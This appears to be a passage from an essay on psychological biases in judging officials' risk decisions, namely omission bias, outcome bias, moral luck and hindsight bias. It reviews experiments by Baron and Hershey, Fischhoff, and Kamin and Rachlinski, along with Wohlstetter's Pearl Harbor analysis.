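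These results are more relevant to officials than the stories about coaches and traders, because they come from ordinary citizens judging people in public positions. But they may partly reflect a general preference for action. In four experiments about trivial behaviour, such as flipping a switch, Sunderrajan and Albarracín (2021), in *Are actions better than inactions?*, found that people tend to prefer action to inaction when they have no other information. People also see actions as more intentional and expect them to have better results, and the expected results explained more of the preference than the perceived intentions did. However, expecting a good result can't easily explain why the Danes still preferred action after a bad one.

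The larger difficulty in applying Olsen's findings to warnings is that his policymakers already faced a problem. Action against an existing problem can fail, but it can't be a false alarm, whereas most evacuations on an 8% flood warning would be. An official who waits after such a warning will usually have no damage to explain, but a policymaker who ignores an existing problem leaves it visible to everyone. Olsen's results should therefore apply best once the river is rising. They may also apply after a missed warning, if hindsight makes people think the danger was visible all along.

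People may also judge actions that hurt someone differently from actions that merely fail. Baron reports that omission bias still appeared in the vaccine experiments when participants imagined being a policymaker deciding for large numbers of children. He also asked two groups of students about a trade agreement that would eliminate 10,000 American jobs but prevent the loss of 11,000 others. Most supported it, but 31% of the first group and 21% of the second were opposed, mainly because some people would lose their jobs. Some people still give extra weight to harm that the government causes, even when the decision-maker holds public office.

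Omission bias also depends heavily on the story people are judging. Baron notes that the share of participants showing it has ranged from zero to over 90%. It was zero in a story about someone who helped plan a crime and then failed to prevent it. Because that person had helped create the danger, participants did not blame them less for doing nothing. The same may apply to an official whose earlier decision put people at risk.

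Political scientists usually count a failure to intervene as inaction only if the government had a plausible alternative. Governments may deliberately wait for better evidence, or stay out of a matter because they believe the state should not be involved. Sometimes they lack the legal power or the means to act, and sometimes they fail to notice the problem. People easily overlook these differences after a disaster, when they ask why the government didn't do something. Waiting when a forecast gives a 3% chance of flooding can be a sound decision, while failing to read the forecast is negligent, but both leave the town unprotected. Officials who carefully decided to wait may therefore have to prove that they made a decision at all.

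### Which choice is the act?

In the tennis story, speaking is clearly an act and silence is an omission. The distinction is often less clear in official decisions, because laws and procedures determine what happens when nobody acts.

| Decision | If officials do nothing | Step that requires an act |
|---|---|---|
| Whether to order an evacuation | Residents stay | Ordering the evacuation |
| Whether to renew an emergency order that is about to expire | The restrictions end | Renewing the order |
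| Whether to approve a risky activity that needs a licence | The activity stays banned | Approving the activity |

Evacuation is the simplest case. Residents stay at home unless officials order them to leave, so giving the order is the act and waiting is the omission. Omission bias therefore favours waiting, while the duty to act favours evacuating.

Suppose officials close the area around a volcano under a 14-day emergency order. The danger is still high when the order expires, but they don't renew it, and an eruption kills people who have returned. Formally, the officials did nothing. If the order had stayed in force until someone lifted it, they would have had to sign a document to let the same people go home at the same risk. People may judge officials less harshly for letting an order expire than for lifting one, just as players in the money game fined others less for letting a timer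 run out than for choosing the same result.

Residents' expectations may reduce that leniency. After two weeks, residents may see the closure as normal, so its end could be the event that stands out. The officials may also have voted against renewing the order. Their vote would be good evidence of a deliberate choice, even though its legal effect was to let the order lapse.

Wording can draw attention to the choice behind an official's inaction. *The making of Homo Honoratus (2023)* describes a randomised trial of messages to people who had not responded to a request for payment. Some messages treated the lack of response as an oversight, and others treated it as a deliberate choice. Calling it a deliberate choice doubled payment rates in the period immediately after the message. The trial measured how people reacted to a description of their own behaviour, so it doesn't show that observers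 would blame them more. Still, an official's critics can use similar wording to present a lapsed order as a deliberate choice, by saying "officials decided to let people back in" rather than "the order expired".

Acting and waiting can switch roles when an official must approve a risky activity. Suppose a ski field on a volcano must stay closed until a regulator allows it to open. Waiting then keeps people safe, and acting exposes them to danger. If the regulator approves and an eruption kills skiers, omission bias and the duty to protect the public both increase the blame. If the field may instead open unless the regulator closes it, a regulator who leaves it open has only failed to intervene, though the risk to skiers is the same. Whether releasing an AI model or halting one counts as the act similarly depends on the default rule.

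Approving a drug or vaccine can also be the protective step. Baron gives the example of one that prevents a disease but occasionally causes side effects just as bad. An official who refuses to approve it allows more people to fall ill. Omission bias makes refusal look safer, but the official's duty to protect public health favours approval. The same conflict arises in decisions about evacuation.

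Baron argues that leaving a decision to the person with authority over it can have good effects, because interfering in other people's decisions weakens the division of responsibility. A local official with no power to evacuate a town may therefore have a good reason not to try. But if the official's job includes passing on warnings, that reason doesn't justify failing to do so.

### When to expect each kind of blame

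Waiting is most likely to draw more blame than acting when the danger is already visible and a particular official has the job and the power to respond. The Danish experiments support this prediction most directly. The football experiments suggest it may also apply when a warning gives officials a clear reason to change course. Critics will also find it easier to blame an official for waiting if they can point to a moment when the official considered acting and chose not to.

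Acting is more likely to draw more blame than waiting when the warning is weak, nobody expects a response, or the decision belongs to someone else. Harm to identifiable people who would otherwise have been safe should also make this more likely, even for an official with a clear duty. When the default already protects people, as with a closed ski field, an official who removes that protection risks more blame than one who leaves it in place, and the duty to protect the public adds to that risk.

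Blame is hardest to predict when an official with a clear duty to act receives a credible but low-probability warning, and both evacuating and waiting could kill someone. Haidt and Baron's results suggest that the duty would reduce the extra blame for a death during the evacuation, and Olsen's suggest that an official who waited might even be blamed more. None of these experiments compares evacuating with waiting when the stated probability and the number of deaths are the same, so they can't settle which official would be blamed more.

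## Outcome bias: rating the decision by its result

People show outcome bias when they judge two identical decisions that turned out differently, so a preference for action or inaction can't explain it. Baron and Hershey looked for this bias in five experiments with students, who had all the relevant information the decision-maker had.

### The bypass operation

In the best-known case, a 55-year-old man with a heart condition has had to give up a job he enjoyed because of chest pain. A bypass operation would relieve the pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. His physician decides to go ahead. In one version the operation succeeds, and in the other the man dies. Baron and Hershey chose 8% after pilot tests so that the decision would look difficult, and they reminded students to rate "the quality of thinking that went into" the decision.

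The scale ran from 3 (clearly correct, with the opposite choice inexcusable) to −3 (incorrect and inexcusable). The 20 students rated the physician's decision 0.85 on average when the patient lived and −0.05 when he died. Across seven pairs of medical decisions, the successful version scored 0.70 points higher on average. Students rated the successful version higher in 44% of comparisons, both versions the same in 46%, and the failed version higher in 9%.

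Baron and Hershey asked the last eight students whether the result should have affected their ratings. Seven said it should not, but had rated successful decisions higher, and one was unsure. Four of the eight believed they had ignored the results, but each had rated successful decisions higher, by between 0.29 and 1.43 points.

Another experiment, with 29 students, ruled out the explanation that students suspected a physician whose patient died of being a poor surgeon or overlooking something. The physician only made the decision, other hospital staff operated, and nobody could have discovered more relevant information. Students also predicted how competent the physician would be in future, as if advising patients choosing a doctor. Baron and Hershey discarded ratings from students who thought that results should count. The remaining students still rated successful decisions higher, and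 expected more competence from physicians whose decisions had turned out well, though only by about 3 points on a 100-point scale.

Gambles leave even less room for hidden facts. In one, a man chooses between $200 and an 80% chance of $300, decided by a fair roulette wheel. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated the decision to gamble 7.5 if he won and −6.5 if he lost. Their ratings also depended on how the rejected option would have turned out. They rated the decision to take the $200 at 15.1 when the gamble would have lost and 9.3 when it would have won. Emergencies often reveal what the alternative would have led to as well, because a town that evacuates can see whether the river floods. Officials may therefore get less credit for an evacuation that went smoothly but proved unnecessary.

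People can even give a decision's result more weight than better evidence about the decision. Baron and Hershey asked 111 students in a course on decision-making to imagine a classmate who twice chooses which of two decks to draw a card from, with each red card winning $20 for both of them. One deck is half red, and nobody knows the mix in the other. Drawing a black card from the unknown deck is a reason to switch decks, and drawing a red one is a reason to stay. The classmate always switches, so a classmate who starts with the unknown deck chooses better after losing the first draw than after winning it. When the classmate started with that deck and won both draws, 13 students became more willing to let the classmate decide for them and 1 became less willing. When the classmate started with it and lost both, 3 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

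One of the medical cases resembles an official's decision to wait. A woman has a 5% chance of cancer, and she and her physician have agreed to treat it only if the probability reaches 20%. An X-ray would detect 80% of cancers but give a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients. Even a positive result would raise the probability to only about 17%, so the X-ray could not change the treatment and skipping it was right. On the 30-point scale, students gave the physician who skipped it −1.0 if the woman was healthy and −9.3 if she had cancer. They gave a physician who ordered the pointless X-ray 11.2 even when the woman had cancer, which fits the preference for action that Olsen found among Danish citizens. When Baron and Hershey used this case again with other students, those students also disliked inaction, but the result hardly affected their ratings. They rated skipping the X-ray at about −11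 whether or not the woman had cancer.

### Why results affect the rating

Baron and Hershey suggest that people over-apply a useful rule. Bad decisions lead to bad results more often than good decisions do, so a bad result is usually a reason to suspect the decision. People may keep using this rule even when they already know everything they could learn from the result.

A result may also draw attention to the arguments on one side. After a death, the 8% risk seems like a stronger argument against operating. Baron and Hershey tested this by asking 41 students how important various arguments were. When a physician had chosen surgery, students gave more weight to the arguments for surgery if it had succeeded. The result had no such effect when the patient had chosen, or in the X-ray cases, but students' ratings of those decisions still depended on the result, so attention can explain only part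 of the bias.

Some students treated luck as a personal quality. One wrote that a good outcome showed the physician "has good luck with his decisions". Others may have doubted that they knew everything the physician knew. Baron and Hershey count this as a bias too, unless the rater has a good reason for the doubt. People judging a government may well have such a reason, since officials who made a mistake have an interest in hiding it.

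### The replication

The between-subjects replication by Aiyer and colleagues used only the bypass case. Participants rated the physician's decision 1.81 on average after a success and 0.45 after a death (d = 1.10). When the patient had made the decision, the averages were 1.76 and 0.90 (d = 0.77). Both effects are large or nearly so. But the average rating stayed above zero even after a death, so participants as a group rated the decision lower but did not condemn it.

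These effects are much larger than the original ones for the same case, which Aiyer and colleagues put at 0.53 for the physician and 0.21 for the patient. The change to a between-subjects design may explain part of the difference. Before rating the decision, participants also had to answer whether the operation had succeeded, which may have drawn attention to the result. Since everyone learned a result, the experiment can't show how much of the gap comes from credit for success and how much from blame for failure.

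The reasons participants gave suggest that failure prompts people to look for faults. In the versions where the physician decided, some participants raised ethical concerns, mostly that the choice belonged to the patient. That objection applies whether the patient lives or dies, but 29 participants raised ethical concerns after a death and only 16 after a success. Similarly, an official who skips a step in the procedure may be criticized for it only if the town floods.

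Unlike Baron and Hershey's students, most participants in the replication thought results should count. On a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely yes), the average was above 4, and only 44 people answered 1 or 2. Those 44 still showed the bias (d = 0.64), but the estimate is imprecise, with a confidence interval from 0.21 to 1.08. Rating the decision by its result was therefore consistent with most participants' own principles, but it was still a mistake about the quality of the decision, because the patient's death could not change the 8% risk the physician had faced. Participants answered this question after rating the decision, so some may have been defending their ratings. People who had read about a success also thought results should count slightly more.

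Aiyer and colleagues also asked participants whether most people would have made the same decision. Agreement averaged 4.04 out of 5 after a success and 3.78 after a death. In an exploratory analysis, this difference explained roughly 15% of the outcome bias. The common defence that "any competent official would have waited" may therefore sound less convincing after a flood. Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a death, the reverse of what the researchers had expected. The lower ratings after a death therefore don't seem to come from greater perceived responsibility.

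### Blame for attacks that a government fails to stop

In *A policy maker's dilemma*, McGraw, Todorov and Kunreuther (2011) studied how people judge a government that fails to prevent a terrorist attack. They first asked 60 students how the US Department of Homeland Security should set its budget. Of these, 55% wanted it to balance the likelihood of attacks against their consequences, and almost nobody wanted it to concentrate on the attacks that would bring the most blame. When 38 other students had to choose between likelihood and severity, 68% chose likelihood.

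People did not apply this principle when they assigned blame. In the first main study, 111 Princeton students rated how much they would blame the government for failing to prevent attacks on well-known buildings, bridges and railway stations. At the end of an hour of unrelated questionnaires, they rated how likely terrorists were to attempt such attacks. They considered a truck bomb more likely than a hijacked plane (4.7 against 3.7 on a scale from 0 to 10), but blamed the government more for the plane (3.5 against 2.9 on a scale from 0 to 6). For each method of attack, students' blame and likelihood ratings were barely correlated (between 0.06 and 0.09, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one).

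The number of deaths made no difference either. Half the students read that the attacks would kill about 50 people and half that they would kill about 300, and both groups assigned similar blame. How upsetting an attack is may matter more. Another group of students ranked 20 possible attacks by how upsetting they were, placing a jet flown into a civilian target second and a truck bomb twelfth.

The second study recruited members of a professional society for decision analysts, who should be especially attentive to odds. Of the 293 who completed it, some rated how much they would blame the government for each of 14 attacks, and the others rated how likely each attack was. Everyone then said how much priority each attack should have in the budget. The average correlation with budget priority was 0.63 for blame and 0.23 for likelihood. Among analysts with a doctorate and at least ten years'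 experience, the gap was wider, with correlations of 0.73 and 0.20.

The analysts had no blame to fear, so their budgets shouldn't be read as attempts to avoid it. A simpler explanation, based on a third study, is that people probably gave an attack both a high priority and a lot of blame because it was terrible. In that study, 115 adults considered 12 attacks adapted from government planning scenarios, and separate groups rated budget priority, blame, severity, emotional impact and likelihood. The correlation between budget priority and blame was 0.79, but it fell below 0.36 once the researchers controlled for how severe, upsetting or deadly the attacks were.

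McGraw and colleagues found no significant relationship between likelihood and the other ratings in this study. But the correlations were around −0.4, and 12 attacks are too few to tell a moderate correlation from chance. The correlations could be negative because people thought the worst attacks were the least likely, so the study doesn't prove that blame and likelihood are unrelated.

The fourth study tested whether information about the odds would help. Some of its 180 participants saw a ranking of the 12 attacks from most to least likely. They were told it came from terrorism experts, but it actually came from 20 ordinary people. Participants who saw the ranking gave likelier attacks a higher budget priority (a correlation of 0.67). Among those who didn't see it, budget priorities had almost no relationship with the ranking (0.03). Blame was almost uncorrelated with the ranking in both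 groups.

If this result is right, officials gain little by pointing out afterwards that an attack was improbable. McGraw and colleagues mention that Condoleezza Rice, then US National Security Adviser, used this defence after the September 2001 attacks, saying she did not think anybody could have predicted them.

The fourth study weakly supports such a strong conclusion, however. Each group had only about 18 people, and a direct test of whether the ranking affected budgets more than blame narrowly missed statistical significance. A ranking also doesn't give probabilities. The least likely of 12 attacks might have a chance of one in ten or one in a million, so participants could not tell whether guarding against it would have been worth the cost. A written estimate of 3% would give an official a better defence than a low ranking.

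McGraw and colleagues attribute the pattern to outcome bias, but their evidence is less direct than Baron and Hershey's. Everyone who rated blame imagined a successful attack, and nobody judged the same precautions after a year without one. The studies therefore can't measure how much blame an official would escape through good luck. They do show that people who imagine a disaster pay little attention to how likely it was.

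Some of this may be reasonable, because officials should consider the size of the loss, L, and a severe attack can deserve priority even if it is unlikely. The students' judgments in the first study are harder to defend this way, because they blamed the government more for the less likely method even though both methods would kill the same number of people. They may have thought that the government had taken on a clearer duty to protect planes, or could more easily have stopped a hijacking. The fourth study found no link between blame and how easy an attack would be to prevent, but average ratings of ease ranged only from 3.4 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale, which left little chance of finding one.

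All the attacks were hypothetical, and none of the studies measured blame for overspending or false alarms. Participants could say the government should have stopped an attack without considering what that would have cost, or how many other precautions would have proved unnecessary.

### When a bad result is evidence of carelessness

When people can't see how carefully officials examined a warning, the result is fair evidence of how careful they were. Suppose that 100 officials are careful and 100 are careless, and that disaster follows the decisions of 5 careful officials and 20 careless ones. Of the 25 officials with disasters, 20 were careless, so someone who knows only that a disaster happened should raise the probability that the official was careless from 50% to 80%.

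Good results are much weaker evidence than bad ones. Of the 175 officials who had no disaster, 80 were careless, so a year without a disaster should lower the probability that an official is careless only from 50% to 46%.

The answer also depends on how common carelessness is. If only 10% of 200 officials are careless, those 20 will have 4 disasters and the 180 careful officials will have 9. A disaster then raises the probability that an official was careless from 10% to about 31%, which is a good reason to open an inquiry but not to assume that the official was careless.

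An inquiry can also count a disaster twice. Baron and Hershey note that governments don't usually set up commissions to examine policies that turned out well. If half of the officials in past inquiries were careless, that 50% already describes officials whose decisions ended in disaster. It would be an error to raise the estimate to 80% for the next official because that decision also ended in disaster.

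Lawyers face the same question when they decide whether a jury should hear how things turned out. *Hindsight Evidence*, an essay in the Columbia Law Review, argues that a result is relevant if it is more likely under one side's account of the facts than under the other's. The essay opens with the American case Sherrod v. Berry, in which a police officer shot a driver who had reached into his coat. Most of the appeal judges thought the jury should not learn that the driver was unarmed, because the officer had not known this when he fired. The dissenting judges thought it could help the jury decide what kind of movement the driver had made and whether to believe the officer.

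The dissenters' reasoning applies to officials who give their own account of a warning. If they say the river gauges showed nothing unusual an hour before a flood, the flood is a reason to check the gauges. Baron and Hershey likewise think results are especially useful when decision-makers have a motive to mislead the people judging them.

The result should count for less as the record becomes more complete. Suppose documents and witnesses have reduced the probability of carelessness to 5%. With the same disaster rates as before, the disaster raises it to about 17%. If the record proves that the officials were careful, the probability is zero, and the disaster doesn't change it.

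A single result also doesn't show how much a precaution is worth. *Hindsight Evidence* compares a treatment that costs $1,000,000 and has a 25% chance of saving a patient with one that costs $50,000 and has a 15% chance. If a patient dies after the cheaper treatment, the death doesn't show whether the hospital should have spent the other $950,000. Similarly, a flood that follows a warning of a 3% chance is no evidence about whether 5% was a sensible threshold for evacuating.

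Researchers have disagreed about how often judging by results is a bias. In 1992, Hershey and Baron criticised other work on the subject for failing to establish that it was one. Lipshitz (1995), in *Judgment by Outcomes*, replied that their argument was a probabilistic version of affirming the consequent. An example of that fallacy is reasoning that because careless officials cause disasters, an official who had a disaster must have been careless. The disaster does not prove carelessness, but it is sound to treat it as evidence if the calculation includes the careful officials who also had disasters. Lipshitz also argued that researchers can study how people judge by results without first deciding whether they are wrong to do so.

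### Moral luck

Some people think that a decision that ended badly deserves more blame than an equally good one that ended well. Philosophers call this moral luck. Kneer and Skoczen, in *Outcome Effects, Moral Luck and the Hindsight Bias*, illustrate it with Frank and Su, who both drive to work carefully. A child jumps in front of Frank's car and dies, while Su arrives without incident. Following Kant, many philosophers hold that people are responsible only for what they can control, which would make Frank and Su equally blameworthy. Yet Thomas Nagel, Bernard Williams and others have thought that we blame the unlucky person more, even when we compare the two directly.

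Kneer and Skoczen tested outcome bias with a story resembling an official's situation. A strawberry farmer houses her workers beside a river that flooded two years ago. She has previously paid for flood protection, but this year she expects no flood and spends the money on the workers' kitchens. In one ending, the river stays low. In the other, a sudden downpour floods the houses and kills a worker and his two children. Each of the 169 participants read one ending. Those who read about the flood blamed the farmer more (d = 0.70) and thought she deserved more punishment (d = 1.18).

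Another 84 participants saw two such farmers side by side, one lucky and one unlucky. The effect on blame fell to 0.49, and more than 60% of participants blamed both farmers equally. In a second story, about a driver who speeds through a junction, 86% blamed both drivers equally. Kneer and Skoczen conclude that moral luck is not much of a philosophical puzzle, because most people don't share the intuition behind it. This seems too quick, since a substantial minority blamed the unlucky farmer more even when they saw both, and a majority view can't settle whether luck ought to matter. Still, the result suggests that people would judge an unlucky official more fairly if they compared that official with a lucky one who made the same choice.

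Luck affected punishment more strongly. Only about half of the participants who compared the two farmers gave them equal punishment. People may have reasons for punishing unequally that are unrelated to the quality of the decision, such as deterring others. Baron and Hershey accept that harsher punishment for worse consequences can make sense as a general rule, because it is usually hard to find out what someone knew. They asked about the quality of thinking partly to keep it separate from the question of punishment. An official might therefore persuade the public that waiting was reasonable and still face demands for punishment.

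In another version of the farm story, the case goes to court and an expert testifies that the chance of a flood that year was 5%. The outcome effect fell to 0.38 for blame and 0.63 for punishment, about half its size without the expert. This is more encouraging than the fourth study by McGraw and colleagues, perhaps because the participants heard a probability. But a stated probability isn't always enough, since participants in the bypass replication knew the 8% risk and still showed a large outcome bias. The expert's figure probably helped because much of the extra blame came from people who, after reading about the flood, thought it had been more likely all along.

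## Hindsight bias: why a warning looks clear afterwards

In *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, Baruch Fischhoff (1975) tested how much knowing that an event happened changes people's view of how likely it was, and whether they notice the change. Students in Israel read 150-word accounts of events they were unlikely to know about. One was a war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The account included points in favour of each side. The Gurkhas were few but brave and fought on familiar ground, while the British commanders had learned to fight on the plains.

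Some students read only the account. Others also read a final sentence that presented one of four outcomes as the real one: a British victory, a Gurkha victory, or a stalemate with or without a peace settlement. The sentence was false for most of these students. Everyone then estimated how likely each outcome had been, given the facts in the account.

Students who read no ending gave a British victory a 34% chance on average, while those who read that the British had won gave it 57%. For a Gurkha victory, the average was 21% without an ending and 38% among students who read that the Gurkhas had won. Fischhoff tested 24 endings this way, across four events. Each seemed more likely to students who thought it had happened, by 10.8 percentage points on average.

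Students' probability estimates rose most, proportionally, for unlikely outcomes. In a case history of a therapy patient, the estimate for one outcome rose from 6.3% to 12.3%. Overall, reading that something had happened roughly doubled the odds students gave it. If the same held for the town by the river, a 3% flood warning would look in hindsight like nearly 6%, just above the threshold for evacuating. Only about 2% of the students who read an ending thought it had been certain, but people can blame officials for ignoring a warning without thinking the flood was certain.

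In another experiment, 80 students tried to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. Their estimates for that outcome were still 9.2 points too high on average, not significantly lower than the original 10.8. In a third experiment, 94 students guessed how students elsewhere had answered without reading an ending. Those who had read an ending themselves guessed 8.7 points higher for that outcome than those who had not. Members of an inquiry face much the same task when they try to imagine how a warning looked to officials.

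### Has the finding held up?

Chen, Kwan and colleagues (2021), in *Retrospective and prospective hindsight bias*, repeated the experiment in which people try to ignore the outcome. They found a medium effect among 890 participants (average d = 0.60). But Seda and colleagues (2025), in *Hindsight Bias: A Preregistered Replication Study*, repeated it with 431 Brazilians and found no significant difference between people who knew an outcome and people who did not. Across all their comparisons, the pooled d was only 0.12. FORRT's entry on *Hindsight is not equal to foresight* lists another failed replication, from 2024.

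The size of the effect is therefore uncertain for short accounts of remote events. The failed replications are weaker evidence against hindsight bias in general, because researchers have found it with other methods and in many other settings. In *Hindsight Bias*, Roese and Vohs (2012) count more than 800 papers on the bias, covering subjects that include medical diagnosis, auditing and elections.

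### Learning from an outcome

Learning what happened is sometimes a good reason to change an estimate. Fischhoff and Beyth (1975), in *I Knew It Would Happen*, give the example of drawing balls from an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue, and putting each one back. After two red balls and two blue ones, the chance that the fifth is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the estimate for later draws should rise, to 57% if every mix was equally likely at the start. But 50% is still the right estimate for the fifth draw, given what was known before it.

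Roese and Vohs draw the same distinction. A doctor who sees a tumour on a new X-ray should use that finding to treat the patient, but the finding doesn't show that a colleague should have spotted the tumour on an earlier X-ray that looked normal.

This distinction also answers an objection to Fischhoff's first experiment. Nobody knows the true chance that the Gurkhas would win, so students who raised their estimates may simply have learned something from the result. Students in the later experiments instead had to say what they or others would have thought without knowing the result. Fischhoff could check those answers against the estimates of people who didn't know it.

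### Misremembering, inevitability and foreseeability

Roese and Vohs distinguish three levels of hindsight bias. After an event, people may misremember their own forecast (memory distortion, "I said it would happen"), see the event as inevitable (inevitability, "it had to happen"), or believe they could have foreseen it (foreseeability, "I knew it would happen"). Roese and Vohs think these levels have partly different causes, but acknowledge that there is little evidence for this so far.

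Fischhoff and Beyth used President Nixon's 1972 visits to China and the Soviet Union to show that people misremember their own predictions. Before the visits, participants estimated the chances of various events, such as a meeting between Nixon and Chairman Mao. Two weeks to six months afterwards, they tried to recall their estimates. They remembered giving higher probabilities than they had to events they believed had happened, and lower ones to events they believed had not. The bias can therefore also make a danger that never arrived seem to have been unlikely.

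A written forecast protects against this kind of error, but good intentions may not, because the error seems to be a side effect of learning. *Hindsight Bias Through Knowledge Updating* describes an experiment by Groß, Kreis and colleagues (2023) in which people estimated values for various objects and later learned some of the true values. Their memories of their own estimates moved towards the true values even for objects whose values they had not seen, and they also got better at estimating new objects.

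Events come to seem inevitable mainly because people explain them. Before an event, people can see that many causes might lead to many results. Afterwards, they look for the causes of a single result and tend to forget the part that chance played. Roese and Vohs report that the bias is stronger when an outcome has a simple explanation, and that a surprising outcome increases it only if people find an explanation for the surprise. An inquiry that turns a confusing week into a clear story may therefore make the disaster look more predictable, even if every fact is true.

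Foreseeability is more closely tied to self-esteem. People who controlled something that went wrong tend to say they could never have seen it coming, while bystanders are more likely to say they knew it would happen. After Benjamin Netanyahu lost the 1999 Israeli election, his disappointed supporters showed more hindsight bias than his opponents did. Officials and residents may therefore sincerely disagree about how foreseeable a flood was.

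### Signals and noise at Pearl Harbor

The historian Roberta Wohlstetter described the problem of judging old warnings before psychologists began to measure it. In *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962), she examined why the United States failed to anticipate Japan's attack in December 1941. American intelligence had evidence that Pearl Harbor might be a target. But according to History News Network's *Roberta Wohlstetter*, other evidence pointed to Siberia, the Panama Canal or the Philippines, and earlier false alarms had made the Americans less alert.

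Wohlstetter called the evidence that pointed to the real attack "signals" and the mass of incomplete and conflicting information around it "noise". Anyone could tell them apart after the attack, but beforehand, she wrote in a passage that Fischhoff quotes, a signal is "obscure and pregnant with conflicting meanings". Anyone who now rereads the early warnings about Covid-19 has the same advantage of hindsight. In the *Hindsight bias* part of his book *Judgment and Decision Making*, Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter strongly influenced his dissertation, and he credits her with showing how hindsight led people to blame the naval commander, Kimmel, and President Roosevelt for missing signals buried in noise.

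Fischhoff's first experiment shows this sorting. Students rated how relevant each fact in the account was to the outcome, on a seven-point scale. The fact that British officers "learned caution only after sharp reverses" scored 5.8 among students who read that the British had won, 4.1 among those who read that the Gurkhas had won, and 4.3 among those who read no ending. Students who were trying to ignore the outcome showed a similar pattern. Knowing the result changed which facts seemed important as well as how likely the result seemed.

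A genuine warning sign can come before most disasters and still usually be a false alarm. Suppose that a town has 10 floods in 1,000 weeks, and that the river gauge gives an unusual reading before 9 of them. The gauge also gives this reading in 291 of the 990 weeks without a flood. An inquiry that looks back from the floods will find that the reading came before 90% of them, which makes ignoring it look reckless. But officials who see the reading don't know whether a flood will follow. Only 9 of the 300 readings come before a flood, so the chance of a flood after a reading is 3%, and waiting is the right decision. To judge the officials fairly, the inquiry would also have to count the 291 readings that were not followed by a flood, which nobody has a reason to look up after a flood.

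### The Duluth flood experiment

Kamin and Rachlinski (1995), in *Ex Post ≠ Ex Ante*, studied hindsight bias using the case of a city that had received a warning. They based the case on an accident in Buffalo, New York, which Temple Law School's *When a Jury Easily Predicts the Past* retells. One night in January 1959, ice pushed a freighter down the Buffalo River, and the freighter tore a second ship from its dock. The bridge operators failed to raise a drawbridge in time, so the ships and ice jammed against it and flooded land for miles.

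In the experiment, the city of Duluth has built a drawbridge over a river that usually freezes from December to April. The city's disaster commission warns that ice or debris caught under the bridge could dam the river and cause a flood. A bridge operator on duty all winter could prevent this by raising the bridge, but would cost $100,000 a year. A flood would cause about $1,000,000 of damage.

Kamin and Rachlinski randomly assigned 76 Stanford students to different versions of a half-hour slide show with recorded voices. In one, 25 students served on a planning committee that had to decide whether to hire a bridge operator. The other 51 served as jurors in a bakery owner's lawsuit. They learned that the city had decided against an operator, and that in the bridge's first winter a barge and large chunks of ice had lodged under the bridge and flooded the bakery.

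Both groups heard the same evidence from six witnesses. In 60 years the river had reached dangerous levels 14 times, in five years, but it had never risen as high as the new bridge. An engineer explained how ice, debris or loose boats could form a dam, and the head of the disaster commission called him overzealous. A dock inspector had seen no boats break loose in winter in his ten years on the job. His retired predecessor said it had happened four or five times in 40 years, but could not recall the occasions.

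The students also received a decision rule that the American judge Learned Hand set out in 1947. Under this rule, someone is liable for not taking a precaution if it would have cost less than the harm multiplied by its probability. This is the cost-loss model in legal form, and it gives a threshold of 100,000/1,000,000, or 10%. Committee members were to hire the operator if they thought the yearly chance of a preventable flood was above 10%. Jurors were to hold the city liable if the chance had been above 10% on the information available when the city made its decision.

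Only 6 of the 25 committee members (24%) would have hired the operator, but 29 of the 51 jurors (57%) held the city liable for negligence for not hiring one. The jurors also estimated a significantly higher chance of a flood than the committee members did.

For about half the jurors, the judge added a warning about hindsight and asked them to think of all the ways events might have turned out differently. The defence lawyer also asked them to imagine that no flood had happened. In this group, 56% held the city liable, compared with 58% of the other jurors.

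### What the Duluth numbers can support

With so few students, the size of the effect is very uncertain. The gap between 24% and 57% is unlikely to be due to chance, but the true difference could plausibly be anywhere from about 10 to 55 percentage points. The comparison between jurors with and without the judge's warning is weaker still, because the two groups had only 25 and 26 people. Even if the warning had reduced findings of liability by 20 points, an experiment this small could easily have missed it.

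The two groups also had different tasks. A committee decides how to spend money, while a trial encourages people to look for someone to blame. Kamin and Rachlinski reply that both groups had to base their decision on the same probability, and that the jurors' estimates of it were higher. They add that real defendants face this difference too, since they make their decisions in something like a committee and defend them in court.

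The estimates are difficult to interpret because many were close to the 10% cutoff. Of the 76 students, 14 answered 5% and 11 answered 15%. Committee members who wanted to hire the operator gave an average estimate of 16%, and jurors who wanted to hold the city liable gave an average of 18%. In both groups, students who decided the other way averaged about 7%. Some jurors may therefore have decided first that the city should pay, and then picked a number above 10% to justify it. That would be closer to outcome bias than to hindsight bias. Kamin and Rachlinski think it more likely that students first judged whether the risk was above or below 10% and then chose a nearby figure, but their data can't show which explanation is right.

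The experiment doesn't show which group was closer to the truth, either. Kamin and Rachlinski acknowledge that the committee may have underestimated a danger that had never materialised. It would still be unfair to hold a city to an estimate that sensible people would not have reached at the time.

### A railway accident, and a patient who turns violent

Hastie, Schkade and Payne (1999), in *Juror Judgments in Civil Cases*, ran a similar experiment with adults eligible for jury service. Participants watched a video about a railway company that had been ordered to stop using a hazardous section of track. A third judged whether the company should comply. The rest learned that an accident had followed, and judged whether the company should pay punitive damages, which courts award to punish reckless or malicious conduct.

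Almost every measure differed greatly between participants who knew about the accident and those who did not. Whether the damage came to $240,000 or $24 million made no difference, just as the number of deaths did not affect blame in the terrorism study by McGraw and colleagues. Participants acting as jurors showed slightly less hindsight bias about liability than those giving their personal opinion as citizens.

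Hastie and Viscusi (2002), in *Juries, Hindsight, and Punitive Damages Awards*, compare citizens with judges in the railway case. Of the citizens who didn't know of an accident, 33% wanted the company to repair the track. Of those who knew of one, 67% favoured punitive damages. Among judges, the figures were 15% and 25%. The gaps don't measure hindsight bias exactly, because people who knew of the accident answered a different question from those who didn't. But punitive damages require more than a finding that the track needed repair, so the difference in questions should, if anything, have made the gaps smaller.

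Some of the evidence concerns judgments of people with a duty to respond to a threat. *Hindsight Bias and Tort Liability* (Peters, 1999) describes a study by Susan and Gary LaBine about therapists treating potentially violent patients. Participants who learned that the patient had later become violent thought the violence had been more foreseeable. They were also more likely to say that the therapist had failed to take reasonable precautions, even though the therapist had acted on the danger, for example by alerting the police.

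### What reduces the bias

Telling people about hindsight bias does little to prevent it. In early experiments that Peters reviews, the bias remained when researchers warned participants about it, urged them to try harder or paid them modest sums for correct answers. Peters's explanation is that people can't correct a distortion they don't notice. In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff concludes that warnings have no discernible effect, but that helping people to reconstruct how things looked at the time might work.

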